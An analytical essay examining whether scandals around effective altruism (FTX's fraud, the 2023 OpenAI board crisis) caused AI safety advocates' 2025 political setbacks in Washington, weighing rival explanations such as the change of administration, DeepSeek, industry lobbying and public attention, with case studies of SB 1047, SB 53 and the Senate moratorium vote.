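# Did Reputational Damage Cause AI Safety's Political Setbacks in 2025? The Rival Explanations and How to Weigh Them

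## Effective altruism, its scandals and the question of cause

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. In politics, the term also covers the advocates who press governments for rules to that end. These advocates suffered setbacks in 2025, above all in Washington, where the federal government dropped or reversed policies they had supported. One explanation is damage to the reputation of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and a main source of money and staff for AI safety. Two scandals had already hurt EA's reputation: the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the failed attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. It is hard to tell whether that damage contributed much to the losses of 2025, because several other events at about the same time could have produced the same losses.

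### How EA and AI safety came to be linked

EA started as a charity movement. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Typical early causes were malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. EA took up AI largely through longtermism, the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. Human extinction would also prevent all future lives, so if causes are compared by the good each dollar does, slightly reducing even a small chance that advanced AI ends humanity can outrank a charity with proven results.

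Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). By late 2023 it was the biggest funder of AI safety. FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried created a second source of money when he set up the FTX Future Fund. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), published a month before FTX collapsed, described millions of dollars going into projects of this kind and into new political action committees, which raise money to influence elections.

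Many effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety teams, and others went to Washington. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes a biosecurity researcher there who called the movement's arrival "an epic infiltration" and asked for anonymity for fear of EA-linked funders.

The two groups still overlap only in part. Many people who feared advanced AI, including Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking, had no connection to EA, and some of those closest to the movement reject the label. Scribner notes that *Time* magazine found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, although neither Dario Amodei, its chief executive, nor Daniela Amodei, its president, has identified as an effective altruist. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, whom some consider a key figure in EA's early days,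 now denies any link. His denial may be a sign that the label has become a liability, but it may also be sincere. By the time of that report, Trump administration officials were attacking EA by name, which would be reason enough to keep away from it whatever one thought of FTX.

Because the overlap between EA and AI safety is partial, a scandal in EA could have hurt AI safety in 2025 only if politicians and their staff treated the two as the same, or if AI safety depended on EA for something that the scandal took away.

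### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried ran both FTX and a trading firm, Alameda Research. He told customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and separate, but he moved billions of dollars of them to Alameda and had colleagues alter FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw almost without limit. He used the money for investments, real estate, repayment of Alameda's loans, and millions of dollars in political contributions to candidates from both parties, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*.

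FTX collapsed in November 2022. The trial judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in early November 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in March 2024. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026.

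Bankman-Fried's connection to EA was well known. He was the movement's best-known supporter and, with a fortune of $16 billion on paper, by far its richest. He had sat on the board of the US branch of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of EA's main organizations. Some critics blamed the movement for more than its association with him. *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* granted that EA had improved on ordinary charity, for instance by backing cash transfers to poor people, but held the movement's political culture partly responsible for the fraud.

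How much EA is to blame depends heavily on an episode from April 2018. Early Alameda employees aligned with EA tried to force Bankman-Fried out over his dishonesty and reckless risk-taking, failed, and resigned together. They also warned the Centre for Effective Altruism not to trust him, but he stayed on its board until 2019. The journalist Garrison Lovely tells this story in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* EA's defenders can say that the first people to stand up to Bankman-Fried were effective altruists. Its critics can reply that the movement's institutions heard the warning four years before the collapse and kept celebrating him. I think neither reading shows that anyone in those institutions knew about the theft.

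The collapse also hurt AI safety financially. The Future Fund disappeared along with the exchange, and grantees lost money they had counted on. If an organization lost influence in 2023 because it could no longer pay its staff, that loss was an effect of the FTX fraud but not of reputational damage.

### The OpenAI board crisis

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI in 2023, and its charter gave it a duty to humanity instead of the usual duty to investors. On November 17, about two weeks after the FTX verdict, four of its six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board." Staff revolted, and Microsoft, a major investor, intervened. On November 21 the company decided to take him back. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to remove him, lost their board seats.

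Both women had well-known ties to EA, which the press quickly noted. Fortune (2023) compared Altman with Bankman-Fried during the crisis and named EA as the link between their companies, though it called OpenAI's case more complicated. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" in Khosla Ventures' *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. The news site Semafor said that EA's followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms." FTX had already made the movement look dishonest, or at least gullible, and the OpenAI crisis made it look incompetent as well, and willing to wreck a company worth some $86 billion.

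The effective altruists on OpenAI's board could not have removed Altman on their own. Toner and McCauley needed the votes of two directors from outside the movement, both of whom had co-founded very large companies. One was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who worried about AI risk but had no comparable ties to EA. The other was Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. Semafor counted him, with Toner and McCauley, as one of three directors out of six with deep ties to EA, but Lovely found very little evidence of this. None of the long-time effective altruists Lovely asked thought D'Angelo was one of them, and he had never been mentioned on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where Toner had 87 mentions and McCauley had 24. OpenAI had made the opposite mistake before the crisis, when it said that none of its directors were effective altruists.

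The directors' motives are also in dispute. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents for a committee of the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, it found that the decision came from a loss of trust in Altman, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that finding, but testimony in Elon Musk's 2026 lawsuit against the company mostly supports it. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and Sutskever confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman denied the accusation under oath.

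The testimony did touch on safety. McCauley testified, according to Piedmont Exedra, that directors doubted their oversight was working just when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes testimony from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review. A dispute about candor at an AI company will sometimes also concern safety, but this testimony falls well short of showing an EA plot to slow down AI.

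However, what people believed in November 2023 may matter more for explaining the politics of 2025 than what witnesses said in 2026, because a false story can damage a reputation as easily as a true one.

### The reputational explanation and its rivals

The reputational explanation is that scandals associated with effective altruism reduced AI safety's political influence and so caused setbacks in 2025. A setback here means a government decision or change of official position that moved policy away from what AI safety advocates sought, such as President Trump's January 2025 repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI.

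The reputational explanation claims that AI safety advocates lost allies in Washington because of the FTX scandal, and that this loss caused their defeats in 2025. The first claim could be true without the second, since those allies might not have been able to prevent the defeats.

Not every bad opinion of EA comes from the scandals. MIT Technology Review reported in October 2022, before FTX collapsed, that complaints about the movement were growing along with its wealth. The researchers in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* objected that EA's funders were distracting Washington from racial bias, privacy and copyright, and suspected them of self-interest. Republicans had a simpler reason to dislike EA, since about 70% of its members lean left, according to a 2024 survey that Forlini cites. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is too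 close to AI companies, which is nearly the opposite of the administration's complaint. An official's harsh words about EA are therefore not evidence for the reputational explanation without some sign that FTX or the OpenAI crisis changed that official's mind or made an old hostility easier to act on.

Four rival causes compete with it:

- **The change of administration.** Trump took office in January 2025 wanting faster AI development and fewer rules.
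- **DeepSeek and race framing.** That same month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, which strengthened the habit of presenting AI policy as a contest with China that the United States must win.
- **Industry money.** Technology companies and investors paid for lobbying and for super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.
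- **Public attention.** Voters may have agreed with AI safety advocates without caring enough about the issue to make politicians pay for ignoring it.

Sorting these out requires three terms from the study of causes. A counterfactual is what would have happened if one cause had been absent and everything else unchanged, such as whether Trump would have repealed the executive order if FTX had been an honest business. A mediator is a step through which a cause produces its effect, such as the president appointing an official partly because the official shared a hostile view of EA. A confounder is a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, which makes them look more closely linked than they are. If investors who resented regulation had both spread the attacks on EA and written the new policy, EA's bad name and AI safety's defeats would have appeared together even if the bad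 name did not contribute to the defeats.

DeepSeek is a rival cause of the setbacks rather than a confounder in the strict sense, although people often use "confounder" loosely for any other possible explanation. Its model came out more than two years after FTX fell and did not affect EA's reputation. Weak public attention and the super PAC money that donors first spent in 2025 are also only rival causes. These causes may account for most or all of the setbacks, but they do not create a false appearance that reputation mattered.

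During 2023 and 2024, several prominent Silicon Valley investors and founders moved towards Trump. They could not have caused the fraud at FTX, but they could have prolonged and spread the damage to EA's reputation by repeating the story to people who had never heard of EA. They could also have shaped the new administration's policy directly, as donors and advisers. The venture capitalist David Sacks has done both, by serving as Trump's AI czar and by accusing EA-linked organizations of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex."

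The realignment does not account for all of the hostility. Khosla, who blamed EA within days of Altman's removal, raised money for Joe Biden the following year. Sacks's role fits more than one causal explanation. If he opposed AI regulation for reasons of his own and found EA a convenient target, the realignment he was part of is a confounder, and an analyst should control for it before attributing any of the setbacks to reputation. If the scandals helped turn people like him against AI safety, or made Trump more likely to appoint them, then his appointment is a mediator, and controlling for it would remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

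## Which setbacks to explain, and when the decline began

AI safety advocates lost some government decisions in 2025 and won others. The table lists the main ones and shows which way each moved policy.

| Date (2025) | Decision | Direction for AI safety | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20 | President Trump revokes President Biden's executive order on AI | Setback | Policy |
| February 11 | Vice President JD Vance plays down safety at the Paris AI summit, and the US and UK do not sign its declaration | Setback | Term |
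| February 14 | The UK renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute | Close to neutral | Term |
| June 3 | The US renames its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Partial setback | Term, and arguably policy and access |
| July 1 | The Senate votes 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws | Gain (a setback averted) | Policy |
| July 23 | The White House releases its AI Action Plan | Mixed | Policy |
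| September 29 | California enacts SB 53, a safety law for the largest AI developers | Gain | Policy |
| December 11 | Trump orders federal agencies to act against state AI laws | Setback | Policy |
| December 19 | New York enacts the RAISE Act, a similar law | Gain, though weakened | Policy |

Trump has given two dates for the first entry, the repeal of Biden's order. His December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), connected the repeal with an order of January 23. But he had told Congress in March that he revoked Biden's order on January 20, and *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), issued that day, lists it among the 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled.

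### Losing access, policy or a word

When people say that AI safety lost ground, they may mean that officials stopped listening to its advocates, that governments dropped policies the advocates wanted, or that officials no longer liked the phrase "AI safety." Reputational damage could have caused one of these setbacks without causing the others.

The phrase clearly fell out of favor. In Paris, Vance said he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about AI opportunity, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). In March the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses the US institute, told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*

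In Britain, little changed except the institute's name. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change." It would leave aside bias and free speech and focus on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, which are closer to what AI safety advocates worry about most. Ten days later, the government warned Parliament that danger might come not just from people misusing AI "but from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

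The American renaming is harder to judge. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security, and told the institute to resist burdensome foreign rules (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He also told it to make voluntary agreements with AI companies and to evaluate cyber, biological and chemical risks. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented this as the institute's "core mission under a new name." Carvao (2025) saw a real turn away from long-term risk and towards speed and global competition. Lutnick's list of tasks supports MacKenzie on weapons and cyberattacks, but it omits the danger of people losing control of AI, which supports Carvao.

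The officials who dropped the word "safety" did not give EA as the reason. NIST wanted its partners to work on "reducing ideological bias," and Lutnick talked about censorship. They seem to have associated "AI safety" more with policing what AI systems may say than with preventing catastrophe. If so, the phrase could have become a liability in Washington even without FTX or the OpenAI crisis.

On policy, advocates lost most in the White House, but even there the results were mixed. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* has a heading for removing "onerous regulation", but it also has headings for biosecurity, testing the most advanced models for national security risks, and research on controlling AI systems and on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the research and oversight but warned that withholding federal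 money from states with strict AI rules would deepen partisan divisions.

Advocates did better in the states. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with the weaker California law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators then won back some stricter terms. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) reports that developers must disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and that a new state office will enforce the law. The final law was weaker than the bill the legislature had passed, but it went far beyond what New York had before. Hochul signed it eight days after Trump's order against state laws.

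None of these decisions directly records a loss of access. Lutnick's description of the renamed institute as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" comes closest, but it shows only that companies gained an official contact, not that officials shut anyone else out. In his December order, Trump also told several agencies to consult his Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, David Sacks, who had attacked EA-linked organizations. In California, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had access to Newsom and thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation," according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The reputational explanation is therefore hard to test, because a bad reputation should affect access first, and public decisions are a poor record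 of who got a meeting.

The setbacks in the table all came from presidents, ministers and their departments, while the gains all needed a vote in a legislature. Anyone who blames reputation has to explain why EA's bad name would matter more in the White House than in the Senate or in Albany. Perhaps a few hostile advisers can decide what a president signs but cannot easily sway a whole chamber. But lobbyists would also find one executive easier to persuade than a chamber, so the pattern fits an explanation based on industry money just as well.

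### The 99–1 vote

The Senate's vote on the moratorium is weak evidence of the AI safety movement's influence, even though it looks like a triumph for the movement. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, wanted the budget bill to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, an attempt at preemption (federal action that blocks or overrides state laws). The Markup (2025) reported that senators negotiated the ban down to five years and limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal funding for AI infrastructure and broadband. Committee Democrats objected that the June 25 wording still put $42 billion in broadband grants at risk.

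Opposition to the moratorium was broad. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the committee's Democrats, lists as opponents 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also appealed to senators, PBS reported. Some Republicans thought their own states already had valuable AI laws, according to Axios (2025).

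Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a weaker version, then abandoned the deal. She told MeriTalk that the wording could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed striking the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to strike it, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that only Senator Thom Tillis voted to keep it.

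Cruz's vote suggests that the count exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. It had already failed by then, so they risked little by voting against it. AI safety advocates wanted this result, but the politicians who led the fight mostly talked about children, artists and states' rights. EA's bad reputation did not prevent the win, and it may not have come up, since Blackburn and the Republican governors were not effective altruists. Trump's December order revived part of Cruz's idea by threatening to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

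### SB 1047

AI safety had already suffered a major defeat in California in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, another of Wiener's bills. According to a republished Verge report, the bill would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and take reasonable care to prevent harm. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would also have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, and be able to switch off models under their control.

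Supporters called this a light touch. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Meta had already promised governments to do such testing, so the bill would only have made those promises binding. The policy writer Dean Ball disagreed in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, noting that the bill would also have made data centers check who their customers were, created an auditing industry with its own regulator, protected whistleblowers and started a public computing cluster. Hardly anyone had debated the data center rule, and Ball took that as a sign of how ambitious the bill was.

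Three organizations sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Some had closer links to EA than others. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill and spoke to people in the campaign, places the Center for AI Safety, founded by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, firmly in the AI safety movement. Teenagers had started Encode Justice to give young people a say on AI. Economic Security California Action came from the progressive left and wanted the computing cluster; the blog jokes that the group "isn't part of our conspiracy." The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, one of the movement's Hollywood allies, is a long-time effective altruist married to Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had removed Sam Altman. An opponent could easily have used that link to connect the bill with the OpenAI crisis.

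The bill had support well beyond EA. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it, and Anthropic came to support it after Wiener's side adopted the company's suggestions. *Astral Codex Ten* gives the votes as 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the state Senate. It also cites a poll, with wording both sides had agreed on, in which Californians favored the bill 62% to 25%.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the startup investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which led the public campaign against it. Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, also opposed it. According to *Transformer*, Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom, as a lobbyist. Ron Conway, an investor with stakes in several AI companies, reportedly lobbied hard. He had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election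 in 2021, according to *Astral Codex Ten*. Both accounts come from the losing side. They show that the bill's opponents could reach the governor, but they don't show what persuaded him.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not mention EA.

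The bill's supporters did not believe him. *Astral Codex Ten* argued that nobody on either side had wanted to regulate small models more strictly, and that Newsom had no plan to do so. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto, supports their doubts because it also places its main duties on large developers. But it demands much less than SB 1047 did, and it followed a report from experts Newsom had asked for advice. He could have sincerely disliked the earlier bill's burden on industry or been doing his donors a favor. We can learn little from his silence about EA, because a governor would be unlikely to express contempt for a movement in a veto message.

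Some signs suggest that opponents attacked the advocates as well as the bill. Critics accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest, and he gave away about $20 million in AI company equity, according to *Astral Codex Ten*. Other opponents called the bill a plot by big AI companies to regulate their competitors out of business. These were attacks on reputation, but they concerned money and motives in the AI industry, and neither depended on FTX.

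### How early the decline began

Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 before Trump won the 2024 election, before DeepSeek released its R1 model and before donors set up the AI super PACs, so none of these can have caused the veto. The FTX fraud and the OpenAI crisis had already happened, so reputational damage could have contributed. But technology companies were already lobbying against regulation too, so we can't use the date of the veto to separate the effect of their lobbying from that of the scandals.

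Axios's *Doomers have lost the AI fight* dated the defeat even earlier, to the week in May 2024 when Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI. "Doomers" is an unfriendly name for people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. The verdict was mainly about Silicon Valley, where Altman's policy of releasing AI quickly had become the consensus and its supporters controlled much of the money. Axios added that doomsday scenarios looked less likely as the public got used to the limits of real AI products. It mentioned the attempt to remove Altman only as a brief challenge to his control, and did not discuss EA or FTX. It said the doomers kept "some footholds in Washington," where Biden's order was beginning to take effect. The movement could therefore have lost the argument inside the industry some months before it began losing in government.

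AI safety had its greatest political successes after the FTX fraud became public, which is a problem for anyone who puts most of the blame on FTX. Biden signed his order on October 30, 2023, almost a year after the exchange collapsed, and Britain held the first AI Safety Summit that November. The OpenAI crisis began less than three weeks after Biden's order, so its timing fits a decline in 2024 better. FTX could still have had a delayed effect, for instance by making the later accusations against EA easier to believe.

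The fight over SB 1047 may have helped create the opposition that AI safety advocates faced in 2025, and this could have happened even with EA's reputation intact. Leicht argued in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto* that advocates had previously been able to present safety rules as common sense because no organized opposition existed. He thought the overambitious bill brought opponents together, and would have even if Newsom had signed it. He called the campaign "the easiest that AI safety policy was ever going to get." Ball was more hopeful and argued that advocates should break the bill into smaller pieces, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections. SB 53 contains both. The laws of 2025 suggest that Leicht was too pessimistic about whether advocates could win again, though Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act support his warning about resistance.

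The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto "a setback for responsible AI development around the world" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Trump's repeal the following January was a different kind of loss for them because it ended a policy already in force rather than blocking a new law. Industry pressure in Sacramento could explain the veto and the change of president could explain the repeal, in which case the two defeats would be separate events rather than parts of one long decline.

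## How a damaged reputation could reduce influence, and the direct evidence

The reputational damage from the scandals could have contributed to these defeats in four ways. Officials may have discounted advice from people with ties to EA. Opponents may have used those ties to discredit a bill or an agency. Politicians and companies that agreed with AI safety advocates may have kept their distance. Advocates and their funders may have held back to avoid being attacked. There is plenty of evidence that people attacked EA, but much less that the attacks changed a government decision.

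### Did officials stop listening?

An official who distrusts EA might refuse to meet its members, stop inviting them to testify, or turn them down for jobs. Calendars and witness lists could reveal this, but learning the reason would usually require interviews with staff.

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described how much access EA had to lose. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created the year before. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, two of them Republicans, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging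 Technology (CSET), and more than $15 million that spring to the RAND Corporation, another think tank that advises the government.

Eleven months after FTX collapsed, EA-linked experts still had an audience, including among Republicans. Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Politico called a well-known effective altruist, testified to a Senate panel that September about existential risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul." Either Romney did not mind Alstott's ties to EA or he did not know about them. Critics in the Politico article suspected he did not know, and complained that the network hid where its people came from.

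This access lasted at least a few months after the OpenAI crisis. The socialist magazine Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (February 2024) complained that the Biden White House had an "open-door policy" for EA think tanks. A hostile magazine may exaggerate its target's influence, but Politico's list of fellows and grants makes the complaint believable.

The best-documented case of officials objecting to someone because of ties to EA involves NIST's AI Safety Institute. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI researcher known for his ties to EA and longtermism. At least two anonymous sources said the employees feared those ties could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also said managers had rushed him through the hiring process. Divyansh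 Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists sympathized with the scientists' worries, but considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

The government appointed him anyway, as Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* reported the following month, though his ties to EA may have lost him the goodwill of his new colleagues. The staff were reportedly worried about what effective altruists believe, not what Bankman-Fried did. The mention of FTX came from VentureBeat's reporter, who described EA as a movement made famous by a "jailbird."

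In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties complained to NIST about its research grants for the new institute, including a possible grant to RAND. According to VentureBeat, they objected that NIST had been secretive and had not announced a competition for the money. The timing, a month after the OpenAI crisis, fits the reputational explanation, but lawmakers could have made the same objections whoever the recipient was.

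All of this happened under Biden. No official in these accounts admits to refusing a meeting or ignoring advice because of EA. The political appointees who made the 2025 decisions had different reasons to distrust the previous administration's advisers.

### Attacks by opponents

Attacks are easier to find than refused meetings because the attackers want people to hear them. But to show that an attack worked, we would also need to find someone who changed a vote or a policy after hearing it.

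People in the AI industry began attacking EA within days of Altman's removal. Semafor's report that the industry was turning on the movement blamed the crisis partly on EA's "strange detachment from practical expertise," as quoted in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, criticized the movement's "self righteousness" in a November 22 message to his staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Cohere CEO Slams Effective Altruism After OpenAI Drama* (2023). Vinod Khosla, who described himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, made fun of "fancy titles" such as director of strategy at CSET, which was Helen Toner's job. By his own account, his article was about how the wrong boards damage companies. But CSET was a think tank that Washington went to for technical advice on AI, and his contempt for Toner could have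 spread to it.

By the summer of 2024, these attacks had reached Congress. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an inquiry into outside groups that paid the salaries of Biden officials. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* called Dustin Moskovitz "a leader of the 'Effective Altruism' movement" and said he was paying for AI fellows at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. It cited a news report from that March, so at least in this case we can trace the story of EA's network from the press to a senator's official action. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* criticized the same network and added that another Moskovitz nonprofit, Good Ventures, had given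 Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

Some of Cruz's arguments resembled what critics with very different politics had told Politico. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, shared the familiar worry about neglecting bias, but she also feared that EA-backed plans to license advanced AI would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, had similar concerns. Cruz agreed that AI companies were using the network against their competitors, but he dismissed the worry about bias. His statement called "algorithmic discrimination" an alarmist phrase that could justify censorship.

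In one of his best-known attacks, in October 2025, David Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks was therefore accusing Anthropic of talking about danger to gain an advantage over its rivals, a business complaint that does not depend on EA.

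*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November he attacked EA directly, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had used $1 billion from EA billionaires to turn Americans against AI. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk from AI and traced much of their money to a few donors. One was Bankman-Fried, the only one in prison for fraud. His share must have been much smaller than Moskovitz's, because Weiss-Blatt found that Open Philanthropy had given by far the most.

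Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He blamed the difference on EA's "propaganda money," but the poll can't show that, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers EA's billionaires talk about.

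The timing of these two attacks limits the effect they could have had. Of the main federal setbacks of 2025, only the December order against state AI laws came after Sacks's posts. He may have said the same things in private much earlier, and a record of those conversations would be stronger evidence than any of his posts.

OpenAI's dispute with its critics that autumn was about a different association. The company subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was Encode, formerly Encode Justice, which had sponsored SB 1047 and helped draft SB 53. OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode in early August and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to Krietzberg's *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (2025). OpenAI wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company,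 had helped found Encode. It also asked for any communications among Musk, Encode and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to a report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*.

Calvin said that Musk had never funded or spoken to Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this and said the subpoenas were part of preserving evidence for the case, according to The Decoder. Either way, OpenAI was trying to connect its critics with Musk, and it didn't need EA's bad reputation to do that. Newsom signed SB 53 less than two months after the subpoenas arrived.

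### Allies, advocates and funders

If allies were avoiding EA, we would expect them to return donations, end fellowships or deny that they had ever been close. Dario Amodei's denial of any link to the movement is one possible example. Two of the Senate offices that Politico contacted in 2023 played down the influence of their Horizon fellows but did not disown them. Todd Young's office said its fellow had only "limited involvement" in AI policy, and Richard Blumenthal's said the senator made his own decisions. Martin Heinrich's office praised the fellows' expertise, and the Senate Commerce Committee had hired its fellow full-time. The offices responded a month before the OpenAI crisis, so their answers are evidence only about the effects of FTX.

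An ally could criticize EA without giving up on regulation. After the OpenAI crisis, Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has given millions to EA-linked nonprofits, said of voluntary arrangements like OpenAI's board that the world "should not rely on such governance working as intended." If companies can't be trusted to restrain themselves, the case for government rules gets stronger.

Sacks's attack on Anthropic prompted an ally, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, to defend the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Hoffman is a prominent Democratic donor, so his support probably did little to help Anthropic in the White House. Amodei responded to the attack by stressing that he agreed with Vice President Vance that AI should benefit people.

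Advocates who hold back are harder to detect because a meeting nobody requests leaves no record. One possible sign of holding back is a change in how Horizon's fellowship was described. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks." By October 2023, those words no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the program. Someone may have removed them because FTX had made the connection embarrassing. But Horizon had also become independent in the meantime, and its director said it did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk.

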